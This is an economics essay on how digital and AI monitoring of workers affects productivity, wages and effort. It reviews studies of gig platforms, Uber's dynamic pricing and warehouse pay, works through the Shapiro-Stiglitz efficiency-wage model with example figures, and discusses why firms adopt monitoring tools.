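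A newcomer to a freelance platform has no reviews, so employers may prefer an established worker even if the newcomer is just as good. *Monitoring and the Cold Start Problem in Digital Platforms* (Liang, Hong and Gu, 2025) examines this disadvantage. Employers who can monitor the work have less need to rely on reputation. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Moral Hazards and Effects of IT-enabled Monitoring Systems in Online Labor Markets* (2017), uses the website Freelancer's introduction of monitoring in 2015 as a natural experiment. It examines whom employers chose, how much competition there was for jobs and how much employers gained. If monitoring helps good newcomers find work, a platform may become more productive through better matching, even if nobody works harder.

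However, freelancers want extra pay for accepting monitoring. In *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on two online platforms for short tasks, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They estimated that workers on Mechanical Turk would need an average of $1.80 more an hour to accept monitoring, or 37.5% of their hourly wage. On Prolific, the average was $1.60, or 28.6%.

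An employer who raised hourly pay by the full 37.5% would need 37.5% more output per hour to keep the cost of each task the same. The field experiments on monitoring mostly found gains well below that. But the employer may be able to pay less than this average by hiring the workers who mind monitoring least. She can also offer less if every other job on the platform is monitored. Drivers may also mind less than freelancers, since a tracker in a car reveals less than a screenshot of a home computer.

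More intensive monitoring raised workers' privacy concerns, which made them less willing to accept it. Telling them about the monitoring policy helped only when the employer collected little information. Letting them remove sensitive material did not significantly reduce their concerns about intensive monitoring. König's suggestion that explanations could reduce resentment may therefore hold for a simple time log but not for constant screenshots.

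Some workers also saw a benefit in monitoring, because a record of their hours makes it harder for a client to refuse to pay. Women were more willing than men to accept monitoring, partly because they expected more of this protection. The minibus drivers in Nairobi may have liked their trackers for a similar reason.

### A U-shaped curve in a questionnaire

*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, preprint, December 2025) reports a U-shaped pattern among 464 Indian gig workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and logistics, with the weakest results at moderate levels of algorithmic control. This does not necessarily mean that platforms in general should control workers either very little or a great deal.

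The study doesn't support that conclusion. It measured performance with an eight-item questionnaire that the workers filled in themselves, and had no data on trips, deliveries or earnings. The U-shape describes how strongly supportive practices, such as training and fair pay, were linked to performance through workers' sense of mutual commitment with the platform. The estimated link was 0.088 under light control, 0.041 under moderate control and 0.092 under heavy control. This link could follow a U even if performance itself fell steadily as control increased.

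Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that heavy control works when its rules are clear. As they acknowledge, their questionnaire mainly measured how intense the control was, so they can't test this with their data. The curve also disappeared when they adjusted for workers' other characteristics with a linear method. They argue that this shows the need for more flexible methods, but it is also a reason to be cautious about a pattern from a single survey at one point in time. The study is weak evidence that clear rules help workers, though they may well do so.

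### Pay after fixed rates in Britain

Uber used to keep a fixed share of each British fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid.

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that represents gig workers, to collect records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. They obtained the records by using drivers' legal right to a copy of their own data.

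| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall came from drivers spending more time waiting. The two rows imply that paid work took up about 60% of their available time before the change and 53% afterwards, while their pay for each busy hour hardly fell. By this measure the drivers became less productive, although nothing suggests that they worked less hard.

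Dynamic pricing may not have caused this. Some drivers blamed a recruitment drive that had put thousands of new cars on the road, and more competition for trips would lengthen waits under any pricing system. Binns and colleagues say their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting. Their volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 British drivers.

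Changes in hourly earnings varied widely around the average. Of 114 drivers with records for the whole year before and the whole year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change.

An Uber spokesperson told the BBC that the company did not recognise the study's figures and that some of the claims were "totally false" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). Uber also said that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, and that its average weekly share of fares had been stable for several years.

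The claim about a stable share is partly compatible with the Oxford results. Uber's average cut per trip stayed at 25%, though the median rose to 29%. Uber also took a larger percentage of expensive fares, so its share of the total passengers paid can be higher than its average cut per trip. For example, if Uber keeps 20% of a £10 fare and 30% of a £30 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £11 of the £40 passengers paid, or 27.5%.

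Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. They don't say whether they adjusted the figures for inflation, which was high in Britain between those periods, so the real increase may be considerably smaller. The figures also leave out Uber's costs, such as staff and computing. They measure how Uber and its drivers split fares, not how much drivers produced per hour.

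Dynamic pricing also made drivers' experience less useful, at least for a while. The Oxford team trained a statistical model to predict a trip's pay from features such as distance and time of day. A model trained on 2021 data explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 data did worse in 2023 than guessing the average for every trip. Drivers who relied on their knowledge of which trips used to pay well might therefore have kept choosing the wrong ones. A model trained on 2023 data explained 89% of the variation in 2024, so drivers could in principle relearn the system.

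The Trades Union Congress, a federation of British unions, wants to ban the practice. It based its case on testimony from almost a dozen workers, some of whom compared their work to gambling, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Their accounts fit the unpredictability in the trip data, but the group is too small to show how common the experience is.

### Whether platforms set pay for each person

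Dynamic pricing can vary pay by trip alone, but critics suspect that it also varies pay by driver. Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using ever-changing formulas and detailed data such as location, behaviour and demand. A platform might, for instance, use its data to identify a driver who accepts almost any trip and offer her less. That would be a rent shift, because the trip is worth the same to the passenger whoever drives.

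Dubal's evidence comes from years of fieldwork with drivers, which can show how they experience the system but not how the algorithm works. An interview on the American radio station WFDD (2023) mentions two brothers who sat side by side and saw slightly different pay for nearly identical jobs. This is suggestive, but the jobs may have differed slightly, or the platform may have been testing prices at random.

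In a statement carried by Michigan Public (2023), Uber denied personalising fares to individual drivers and said it does not consider their acceptance rate, total earnings or trip history when it calculates fares. Lyft, its main American rival, said Dubal's paper was biased and relied on cherry-picked data.

Uber's chief executive later told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Binns and colleagues quote this remark, in which he also spoke of targeting trips according to drivers' preferences and behaviour. It doesn't necessarily contradict the denial, because Uber could send airport trips to drivers who like them while offering everybody the same money for the same trip. Dubal's definition covers both targeting trips and paying drivers differently for the same trip, because the choice of who gets which trip also affects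 hourly pay. The two practices affect productivity quite differently, since sending drivers the trips they prefer may reduce refusals and waiting.

The most direct test so far is a preliminary paper by Jyotsana Kala, *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2026). It uses a difference-in-differences comparison to study Uber's 2022 switch from fixed rates to algorithmic pay in parts of the United States. Kala reports that earnings per trip fell and pay gaps between drivers widened, with larger losses for drivers who rejected few offers. But Kala also reports that drivers waited less between trips and passengers paid lower fares. If the finding on waiting holds up, algorithmic pay improved the matching of drivers with passengers.

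Kala reads the larger losses among undemanding drivers as a sign that the algorithm had learned how little they would accept. But the same change also let drivers see the fare and destination before deciding, so selective drivers may have taken the better-paid trips and left the rest to others. That would widen pay gaps even if Uber offered everyone identical terms. In the British data, the drivers whose pay held up under dynamic pricing tended to accept slightly more offers than the others, which also complicates Kala's account.

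Testing Kala's explanation requires records of the offers that drivers refused, which data on completed trips leave out. Uber has those records, and it also has a feature that shows one trip to several nearby drivers at once. If drivers who are equally far from the passenger are offered different pay for the same trip, and the lower offers consistently go to those who rarely refuse, Kala's explanation is probably right.

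## How monitoring can raise profit without raising productivity

Some firms pay an efficiency wage, which is above the market rate, to discourage slacking. If monitoring catches slackers sooner, a firm can cut that wage and raise its profit without raising output. This transfers income from workers to the firm, as critics suspect Uber's pay-setting does. The theory is more than forty years old, but the evidence on whether monitoring lowers wages is mixed.

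### The lowest wage that prevents shirking

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked what a firm must pay when it can't see how hard people work. In their model, a worker either makes an effort, which lowers her utility by *e*, or shirks and produces nothing. The firm catches shirkers at a rate *q* and dismisses them. If *q* is 0.5 a year, the firm takes two years on average to catch a shirker. Workers also lose or leave their jobs for other reasons at a rate *b*, and they discount the future at a rate *r*. *U* is the flow value of unemployment, which includes benefits, free time and the prospect of another job.

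Shirking saves the worker *e* a year but puts her job at risk. Let *V* be how much better off she is with the job than without it. She will make the effort if the expected loss from shirking, *qV*, is at least *e*. So *V* must be at least *e*/*q*, which is the effort she could expect to avoid before the firm caught her.

An honest worker's job is worth *w* − *e* − *U* more to her each year than unemployment. She expects this advantage to end at the rate *b* and discounts it at the rate *r*, so its total value is *V* = (*w* − *e* − *U*)/(*r* + *b*). Setting this equal to *e*/*q* gives the lowest wage that stops her from shirking:

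*w* = *U* + *e* + *e*(*r* + *b*)/*q*

The first two terms compensate her for what she gives up by working and for the effort itself. The third is the efficiency-wage premium, which shrinks as detection gets faster and grows with *b*, because a worker who will soon leave anyway has less to lose from being fired.

### The same output for less pay

Suppose *U* is 10, *e* is 4 and *r* + *b* is 0.2, with money in dollars per hour and rates per year. Without software, *q* is 0.5, so the premium is 4 × 0.2/0.5, or $1.60. The firm then installs a system that costs 50 cents an hour and raises *q* to 2, which cuts the average time to catch a shirker from two years to six months.

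| Dollars per hour of work (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 20.00 | 20.00 | 0 |
| Wage | 15.60 | 14.40 | −1.20 |
| Cost of monitoring | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| **Firm's profit** | **4.40** | **5.10** | **+0.70** |
| **Worker's gain over unemployment, after effort** | **1.60** | **0.40** | **−1.20** |
| **Firm and worker together** | **6.00** | **5.50** | **−0.50** |

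Nobody shirks before or after the software is introduced. The higher wage prevented shirking before, and the software now replaces most of that premium. The firm gains 70 cents an hour, the worker loses $1.20, and society loses the 50 cents that the software costs. The firm would pay up to $1.20 an hour for the software, even though it adds nothing to output.

Each further improvement in monitoring saves the firm less. Raising *q* from 2 to 8 would cut the wage by only another 30 cents, so a firm that already catches slackers fairly quickly has little to gain from watching every keystroke.

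The loss to society also depends on the price of the software. If it cost 5 cents an hour instead of 50, society would lose only 5 cents, but the worker would still lose $1.20. Cheaper AI tools therefore weaken the complaint that monitoring wastes resources, but not the complaint that it makes workers poorer.

### What the example assumes

All workers in the example are alike, dismissal is the only punishment, and the firm employs the same number of people before and after it installs the monitoring software. Workers don't resent the software, and the firm never dismisses an honest worker by mistake.

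Mistakes by the software would reduce the saving. Suppose it gets honest workers dismissed at a rate of 0.1 a year, perhaps because it counts trips to the toilet as idleness. Then *r* + *b* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the wage has to be $14.60 instead of $14.40, because workers who may lose their jobs even if they work hard have less reason to do so.

The most important assumption is that *U* stays at 10. This is reasonable if only one small firm installs the software, because pay elsewhere doesn't change. But *U* includes the prospect of another job, so it falls if other firms monitor too and cut their premiums.

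For example, suppose benefits and free time are worth $6 an hour, and a dismissed worker takes two years on average to find a new job, a rate of 0.5 jobs a year. Before monitoring, *V* is 8, so *U* is 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10, as above. If every firm raises *q* to 2, *V* falls to 2 and *U* to 7. The wage then drops to $11.40, a cut of $4.20 instead of $1.20. This assumes that jobs remain equally hard to find, which may not hold if labour becomes that much cheaper.

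### Why firms might monitor too much

Shapiro and Stiglitz also found that when firms choose how closely to monitor, they monitor too much if output grows in proportion to the number of workers. A firm that hires somebody makes jobs slightly easier to find, so workers at every other firm fear dismissal less, but the hiring firm ignores this effect. In this case, taxing monitoring and returning the proceeds to firms as a lump sum would increase total welfare. Without the assumption about output, firms in the model still generally choose the wrong amount of monitoring, but not always too much.

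*The labor market and corporate structure* (Acemoglu and Newman, 2002) reaches a more general result by comparing what a firm pays with what work costs society. A firm tries to minimise the wage plus the cost of monitoring. The cost to society is the worker's effort plus the cost of monitoring, and it excludes the wage because the wage only moves money from the firm to the worker. A firm that monitors workers to lower wages therefore spends real resources to reduce a transfer, which is why Acemoglu and Newman call monitoring a type of "rent-seeking". In their model, an unregulated market never produces the largest possible surplus.

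The case for less monitoring is that workers would gain more than owners would lose. In the example above, removing the software would give the worker $1.20 more and the owner 70 cents less, raising the total by 50 cents. In principle, the worker could compensate the owner. But if she did so by accepting lower pay, the premium would shrink and she would have a reason to shirk again. Acemoglu and Newman therefore find that, given what firms can observe, no policy could help workers without hurting owners.

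Their model also implies that a minimum wage reduces monitoring. A worker with a well-paid job has a lot to lose, so the firm can spend less on supervision. Employment falls, but total output net of effort and monitoring costs may rise or fall only a little.

As suggestive evidence, Acemoglu and Newman note that the United States and Canada had more managers per worker than Japan, Spain, Italy or Norway, and that the ratio rose rapidly in both North American countries between the 1970s and the 1990s. American production workers' wages fell over much of that period, as the model predicts. But the comparison covers only six countries, which may define a manager differently, and managers do much more than monitor workers.

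### More effort for the same pay

A firm can also keep the wage the same and use monitoring to demand more work. Under the formula, a firm paying $15.60 with a *q* of 2 can ask for effort that costs the worker $5.09 an hour instead of $4. She will still make that effort because the firm would soon catch her if she didn't.

Output per hour will now rise, even if output per unit of effort doesn't.

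Society can still gain if the extra parcels are worth more per hour than her extra effort, at $1.09, plus the software, at 50 cents. It gains $1.41 if they are worth $3 an hour but loses 59 cents if they are worth only $1. The firm gains in both cases because it doesn't pay for the extra effort, so we can't judge from its profit whether the faster pace was worthwhile. The Nairobi minibus owners' gains also came partly from unpaid effort, since their drivers spent longer on the road for about the same revenue.

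In *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, Skott and Guy (2007) argue that information technology has had this effect on low-paid workers more generally. Their example is truck drivers. Before the 1980s, an employer had only a vague idea of where a driver was. Satellite tracking then let the employer see and remove slack in the driver's schedule, although the job required the same skills as before. Hubbard credited similar equipment with better dispatching, and both accounts may be right.

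Skott and Guy modeled two groups of workers, with technology making only one group easier to monitor. They simulated how that group fares when the firm's ability to monitor it doubles.

| How easily the firm can substitute one group for the other | Effort | Wage | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily | 0.63 → 0.72 | 5.35 → 5.73 | 19% → 18% |
| Less easily | 0.61 → 0.69 | 4.65 → 4.63 | 20% → 19% |
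| Hardly at all | 0.56 → 0.61 | 3.12 → 2.55 | 23% → 25% |

The monitored workers put in more effort in all three cases, but their reward varies widely. Suppose a warehouse needs packers and planners in nearly fixed proportions. If each packer works harder, the warehouse needs fewer packers for each planner, so packers' wages fall. If the warehouse can easily use packers in place of planners, the extra effort makes packers more worth hiring, and they end up better off overall despite working harder.

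The result therefore depends on how easily firms can substitute between workers with more and less power in the workplace, and Skott and Guy knew of no estimates of this. They consider the second and third rows more realistic, based on estimates for skilled and unskilled workers. All the rows come from simulations with chosen parameters, so they show only that a large effect is possible.

Economists usually attribute at least part of the growth in American wage inequality since the late 1970s to technology that raised the demand for skill. *Power Biased Technical Change* argues that better coordination and control may also have contributed, by reducing the premiums of workers low in the hierarchy. The two explanations are hard to separate because skilled workers also tend to have more power.

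In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) extends this concern to artificial intelligence. He argues that developers and users are currently directing AI to empower companies and governments against workers and citizens. He thinks these harms are not inherent in the technology, but that promoting competition may not be enough to contain them, though he concedes there is no conclusive evidence that they are imminent or substantial. In a statement to the US Senate, he was more definite, saying that intensive AI monitoring is bad for workers and generates little productivity growth. That claim is too broad for some of the systems in earlier sections, such as AI feedback for debt collectors, but those worked as coaching. He may be right about systems that only watch for slacking.

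### Lower wages and more jobs

Cheaper labour could lead firms to hire more people. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, unemployment exists because firms can't cut the wage premium without causing people to shirk, so better monitoring reduces unemployment as well as wages.

In the earlier example, the wage fell to $11.40 when every firm monitored and jobs remained hard to find. But if firms hired so many people that finding a job took six months instead of two years, *U* would return to 10 and the wage would be $14.40. Unemployment would fall from 23% to 7%, assuming workers leave or lose their jobs at a rate of 0.15 a year.

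In that case, somebody who had a job all along would be $1.20 an hour worse off, but many others would have a job for the first time in years. Averaged over employed and unemployed people, the value of pay, benefits and free time, minus effort, would fall by only about 2%, from $10.31 to $10.09. Total output would be about a fifth higher if the new workers were as productive as the old ones.

Firms would have to expand a great deal to produce that result. A shop with a fixed number of customers or a warehouse with a fixed number of orders has little reason to hire more workers when wages fall. The objection is therefore more convincing for an industry that can sell much more at a slightly lower price.

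### Rewards instead of threats

Monitoring could also let a firm reward good work instead of relying on the fear of dismissal. Shapiro and Stiglitz considered a performance bond, a deposit that a worker forfeits if the firm catches her shirking. Many workers couldn't afford one, and a firm could falsely accuse a worker of shirking and keep her money. A detailed record that both sides can inspect would make such accusations harder to get away with. It would also make bonuses more credible. When the warehouse that Abeler and colleagues studied tied a bonus to scan data, most of the gain went to the workers.

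But accurate records don't guarantee fair rewards if workers have few other options. *Motivation Under Monopsony* (Stratton, 2026) models a labour market in which people seldom receive outside offers. Employers have little need to raise pay after unexpectedly good work, since the worker is unlikely to have another offer, while unexpectedly poor work leads to a large pay cut or the end of the job. Workers therefore aim for acceptable rather than excellent performance. In such a market, better records could expose bad weeks without bringing much reward for good ones.

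Rules on how firms use the data may help. *Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) models employee representatives as limiting the employer's power to use monitoring data to punish workers. These limits make monitoring less useful for discipline, but workers also resent it less. If discipline were the only benefit of monitoring, firms with such representatives should monitor less.

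Burdin and colleagues found the opposite in 2019 data on more than 21,000 European workplaces. Those with employee representation used more digital monitoring. The pattern was similar when they compared workplaces on either side of the size thresholds at which national rules on representation change, so the result is less likely to reflect only differences between large and small firms. Many European employers therefore seem to want monitoring even when they can't freely use it to punish workers. However, the study didn't measure what happened to wages or output.

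### Workers who leave

In the first example, the monitored worker still earns 40 cents an hour above the lowest wage at which she would prefer the job to unemployment, so she stays. She would rather work for a firm that pays $15.60, but in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model such firms have no vacancies. Where workers are scarce, a firm has to match what other firms pay, so better monitoring doesn't let it cut the wage.

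Workers may also dislike monitoring itself, in which case the firm has to pay them more to accept it. If that takes an extra 70 cents an hour, the firm's whole gain disappears. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, Liang and colleagues estimated that the average worker wanted an extra $1.80 an hour to accept monitoring. If the firm in the example had to pay that much, monitoring would lose it $1.10 an hour.

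*Money or Monitoring*, the experiment at the Chinese electric car maker, found that recruits at the closely watched workstations were about 12% less likely to still be with the firm at the end of the year. The gap appeared about a week after the extra visits began. Their hourly pay hadn't changed, so they were apparently reacting to the scrutiny itself. Their managers rated them higher on quality and safety, but not on production.

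But quitting protects workers only if they can find a better job. Shapiro and Stiglitz expected their theory to apply mainly to lower-paid, lower-skilled jobs, where workers often can't find one.

### Whether monitoring lowers wages in practice

If the theory is right, jobs that are hard to monitor should pay more than similar jobs that are easy to monitor. People who seem alike do earn different pay in different industries, but Acemoglu's lecture slides *Efficiency Wages* (2024) list other explanations. Some jobs are less pleasant, some industries attract more capable people in ways the data don't show, and some profitable firms share their profits with workers.

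Comparisons within an industry or firm are more informative, and Acemoglu describes two from 1991. Alan Krueger compared American fast-food restaurants run by franchisees with those run by the parent company. A franchisee keeps the restaurant's profit and so has more reason to watch the staff than a salaried manager. As the theory predicts, pay was higher in the company-owned restaurants and rose faster with time in the job. But the two kinds of restaurant may differ in other ways, and Krueger didn't measure monitoring itself.

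Peter Cappelli and Keith Chauvin studied a carmaker whose union contract set the same wage at every plant, although local wages varied. Plants that paid more relative to local wages dismissed fewer workers for disciplinary reasons. This supports the idea that workers are less likely to misbehave when their job pays better than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that firms pay less when they monitor more.

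Other research is less favourable. Strobl and Walsh describe the evidence on monitoring and wages as mixed, with small wage differences at best, while Sessions cites a 1990 study by Erica Groshen and Krueger in support of a trade-off. The mixed results may partly come from the assumption that effort is all or nothing. If effort can vary, a firm with better monitoring may ask for more effort and have to pay for it. In the first example, introducing the new software and raising *e* from 4 to 6 would bring the wage to $16.60, higher than before.

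Dittrich and Kocher (2011) tested a model of this kind in the laboratory, with employers who set both pay and monitoring. The model predicts that pay and monitoring rise together, and participants' choices broadly fitted this prediction. Some workers worked harder in return for generous treatment, but employers who relied on generosity alone lost money.

At the carmaker, bonuses and extra monitoring did not clearly strengthen or weaken each other's effects. The experiment covered only 79 workstations, so it could easily have missed a moderate interaction. It also held recruits' hourly pay fixed, whereas the rent-shift theory concerns how a firm changes pay after it installs monitoring. A better test would introduce tracking software at random times across several hundred sites, then compare new recruits' wages over the next few years with wages for similar jobs nearby.

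### Longer days in jobs exposed to AI

Monitoring could also lead people to work longer hours. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses time diaries from about 124,000 Americans outside the technology sector between 2004 and 2023. It measures each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of the occupation's tasks with the text of AI patents.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, weekly working hours in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 relative to those at the 25th percentile. Over the whole period, the same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 extra hours a week, or about half that when the researchers compared each occupation with itself over time.

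Most of the rise in working hours with AI exposure is not directly related to surveillance. Hourly wages also rose with exposure, which suggests that AI made an hour of work more valuable. In that case, working longer can be a sensible choice. The evidence on monitoring comes from the sudden move to remote work in 2020. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more in those exposed to AI monitoring tools, as Holmström's theory predicts.

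Hours rose more where a few employers dominated local hiring for an occupation, and where firms faced strong competition for customers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that in such markets the gains from AI went mainly to firms, consumers or both. They also report that workers in exposed jobs became less satisfied with their work-life balance. These findings fit a shift of rents away from workers better than shared gains, but the evidence is indirect because the study infers who benefited by looking at where hours rose most.

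These effects may be overstated. An extra 3.75 hours is more than 9% of a 40-hour week, which is a lot to attribute to a new technology in its first year. Patent texts show which tasks AI might affect, but not whether employers had bought the software. Jobs exposed to remote monitoring may also be those in which people working from home in 2020 found it hardest to end their workday, with or without surveillance.

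Longer hours are also weak evidence of higher productivity. If a salaried employee works 43.75 hours instead of 40 for the same money, her hourly pay falls by nearly 9%. Her employer may gain a good deal even if she gets no more done per hour.

### Paying more instead

A firm can also make its workers more productive by paying them more. *The Payoffs of Higher Pay* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026) studies a large American company that set a company-wide minimum wage of $15 an hour during the pandemic. About half of its more than 40 warehouses already paid that much. The others had to raise base pay by 50 cents to $2, so the researchers could compare warehouses with larger and smaller increases.

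A pay rise of $1 an hour, or 5.5%, halved the rate at which workers left and reduced absences by 18.6%. Boxes moved per worker-hour rose by 5.7%. On these figures, the labour cost per box stayed about the same even before counting savings on recruitment, so workers earned more, in return for any extra effort, at no loss to the company.

The company had little individual monitoring that could explain this. It did not systematically track each worker's output, partly because speed is a poor guide to quality in these warehouses. A worker who grabs boxes quickly and knocks others out of place slows her colleagues down. The researchers therefore measured the output of the whole building.

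The main weakness is the timing, since workers may have responded unusually strongly to pay during the pandemic, but a $2 raise at one warehouse a few years earlier had similar effects. About half of the fall in absences remained when Emanuel and Harrington followed the same individuals, so the raise changed people's behaviour as well as who stayed.

Emanuel and Harrington found that productivity rose about one for one with pay, so a firm that cut wages after installing scanners could lose as much in output as it saved. If software kept output steady whatever the wage, underpaying workers would become profitable. In their model, a firm facing the labour supply they estimated would then pay workers about 10% less than they add to revenue. The study doesn't show that higher pay works better than monitoring, because no warehouse tried monitoring instead.

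But while a scanner may keep a packer working, it doesn't give her a reason to stay with the company, as the higher wage did. Suppose that in the first example the wage cut doubles the rate at which people leave, from 0.15 to 0.3 a year. Workers who are likely to leave sooner have less to lose from being fired, so the firm can cut the wage only to $14.70, and its gain after paying for the software shrinks from 70 to 40 cents an hour. If recruiting and training each replacement costs more than about nine weeks' pay, the firm would have made more money without the scanners.

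## Why firms adopt monitoring systems

Few firms publicly explain why they monitor their workers, and those that do have reason to choose their words carefully. Many seem to expect monitoring to improve output or decisions, but few are known to have checked whether it does. Some now want the recordings for a purpose unrelated to worker effort.

A firm can have several motives at once. Each should leave different evidence behind.

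| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Measured productivity gains | Results of a trial that the firm ran before the rollout |
| Expected gains that nobody measured | Forecasts in planning documents, without a comparison group |
| Lower wages or harder work | Pay that falls, or targets that rise, once the system is in place |
| Less theft, fewer accidents, legal protection | Adoption that follows losses, claims or new legal duties |
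| Distrust of remote staff | Monitoring that continues even where remote workers' output holds up |
| Control for its own sake, or against unions | A firm that keeps the system at a known loss, or aims it at organisers |
| Imitation and vendor marketing | Firms with very different jobs buying the same package |
| Data to train AI | Detailed records of how people work that play no part in judging them |

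Only the first reason would make a firm's decision to adopt monitoring good evidence that monitoring raises productivity.

### What employers answer

The OECD summary of its employer survey gives managers' reasons for avoiding algorithmic management, but not their reasons for adopting it. The main reason for avoiding it was high cost, followed by staff resistance in Japan and the four European countries, and by a lack of skills in the United States. Firms evidently weigh the price against some benefit, which is compatible with every row of the table. The resentment that Frey described also seems to deter some employers from trying such systems.

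Managers who use the tools said their decisions had improved because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the full paper on the survey, adds that managers often found their own jobs more satisfying. The people who choose the software may therefore benefit from it even if their staff produce no more.

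The answers offer limited support for a punitive motive. Across the six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good work, and 14% used it to sanction poor work. But even where the software doesn't issue punishments, supervisors can use what it shows to punish workers themselves, as Amazon's managers sometimes do.

Differences between countries are harder to explain by productivity. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes that 55% of American firms monitored workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan. The usefulness of such monitoring is unlikely to vary that much between countries.

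The law probably explains part of the gap. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) quotes Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, as saying that the United States has no federal limit on worker surveillance. German courts, by contrast, allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime. If many European firms would monitor conversations if the law allowed it, adoption rates reflect legal limits as well as firms' preferences.

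### Gains that firms expect and gains they measure

Nobody seems to have counted how many firms run a controlled test before they introduce monitoring. The OECD asked managers about other precautions, including risk assessments, software audits, written guidelines and consultation with workers. Nearly 90% said their firm had at least one, most commonly guidelines. A firm could have all of these without comparing output with and without the system.

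Testing is probably less common than it appears from published experiments, because researchers can only write about firms that agreed to a trial. Even a company with the staff to run a trial may decline, as Amazon did when an internal team proposed testing a short pause for pickers. Amazon's estimate of savings from software that moves warehouse workers between tasks was also based on a projection rather than a measurement.

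A firm can test a system without disrupting its business. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes a laboratory experiment at three German manufacturers, where workers used a simulated system that the researchers could alter to affect productivity and job quality. A firm could learn something from such a simulation before buying a system, but not how people behave once their jobs are at stake.

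Some firms have a good reason not to test whether monitoring software raises productivity. Suppose an app costs $10 a month for a worker whose employment costs $5,000 a month (invented figures). The app pays for itself if it saves 0.2% of that cost. If output varies between workers with a standard deviation of 15%, a simple trial would need nearly 90,000 people in each group to detect a gain that small reliably, so an employer with 200 staff can only guess whether the app is worth buying. A loss of 0.2% would be just as hard to detect, so cheap software can spread without anybody knowing whether it pays for itself.

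The best evidence that firms do seek higher productivity comes from a study of which firms buy software for managing staff, a category much broader than surveillance. In *Three-Way Complementarities* (2012), Sinan Aral, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lynn Wu found that adoption was highest in firms that also had performance pay and analysed data on their workforce, and that these firms gained most from the software. Holmström's theory predicts this pattern. Productivity rose when the systems went live, not when firms bought them, so the result doesn't just reflect successful firms having money to spend.

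Evidence that firms monitor in order to cut wages or speed people up is mostly indirect. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, finds that algorithmic management often increases work intensity even where human managers keep oversight, but this doesn't show that firms adopted it for that purpose. Amazon's leaders came closer to stating a motive when they asked for safety proposals that would not reduce the work rate. No comparable document shows a firm buying monitoring software to lower pay, but few executives would put such a plan in writing.

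### Burger King's headset and other bundles

When a product does several jobs, it can be hard to tell why a firm bought it. Burger King is testing headsets with an assistant called Patty, which can explain how to make a menu item, alert a manager when the drinks machine runs low and take sold-out items off the digital menu. It can also track whether staff say "welcome", "please" and "thank you".

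Burger King told the Associated Press that this last function is for coaching and "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts", Fortune (2026) reports. In its statement, the company mentions reinforcing hospitality and helping managers recognise their teams, but not sales or speed. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI to Make Sure Human Employees Say* nevertheless describes Patty as rating employees on their friendliness.

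Part of this disagreement may be about whether a score describes a restaurant or an individual worker. According to The Jerusalem Post, Patty listens from the moment a car arrives until it leaves, and the phrases it hears can feed into a friendliness assessment for the whole restaurant. But one person may take all the drive-through orders during a quiet hour. If a manager can see the restaurant's hourly scores, she can also see that person's score, whatever the company intended.

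Burger King planned to expand Patty from about 500 restaurants to 7,000 by the end of 2026. The pilot would be more than large enough for a controlled test if the company chose the restaurants at random and compared their sales, complaints and staff turnover with those of the others. An owner might reasonably want Patty for the stock alerts alone, and would get the tracking of polite phrases with them.

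Firms can acquire monitoring tools without deciding to monitor anyone when a vendor adds them to software the firms already use. In 2020, Microsoft added a "Productivity Score" to its widely used office software, which let managers see how often named employees sent emails or joined chats. Microsoft removed the names within weeks, after criticism.

In the OECD's American results, firms also appear to have bought their tools in bundles. Most managers reported at least ten of the 15 tools, and very few reported fewer than eight. If each firm had chosen only the tools that suited its jobs, the numbers should vary more, because a law office and a warehouse need different things. But managers may also have ticked every option that sounded familiar. The results don't show that sales pitches or other firms' examples persuaded anyone to adopt the tools, and there is little direct evidence that firms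 imitate each other.

### Theft, accidents and legal duties

Ajunwa told Reuters that employers have long used computer logs and screenshots to look for misconduct or time spent on private business. The American restaurants that installed theft-detection software clearly had such a motive. Their revenue gain was much larger than the theft the software detected, so the main benefit of monitoring can differ from a firm's reason for adopting it.

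Some firms adopt monitoring because the law requires it. American trucking firms installed electronic logs to comply with federal rules, and since 2018 European investment firms have had to record phone calls about clients' trades. Their adoption is therefore not evidence about whether monitoring raises productivity. But once a bank has recorded calls, it can grade them at little extra cost, so a system that began as legal protection can become a way of scoring staff without anyone justifying the new use.

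### Staff whom managers can't see

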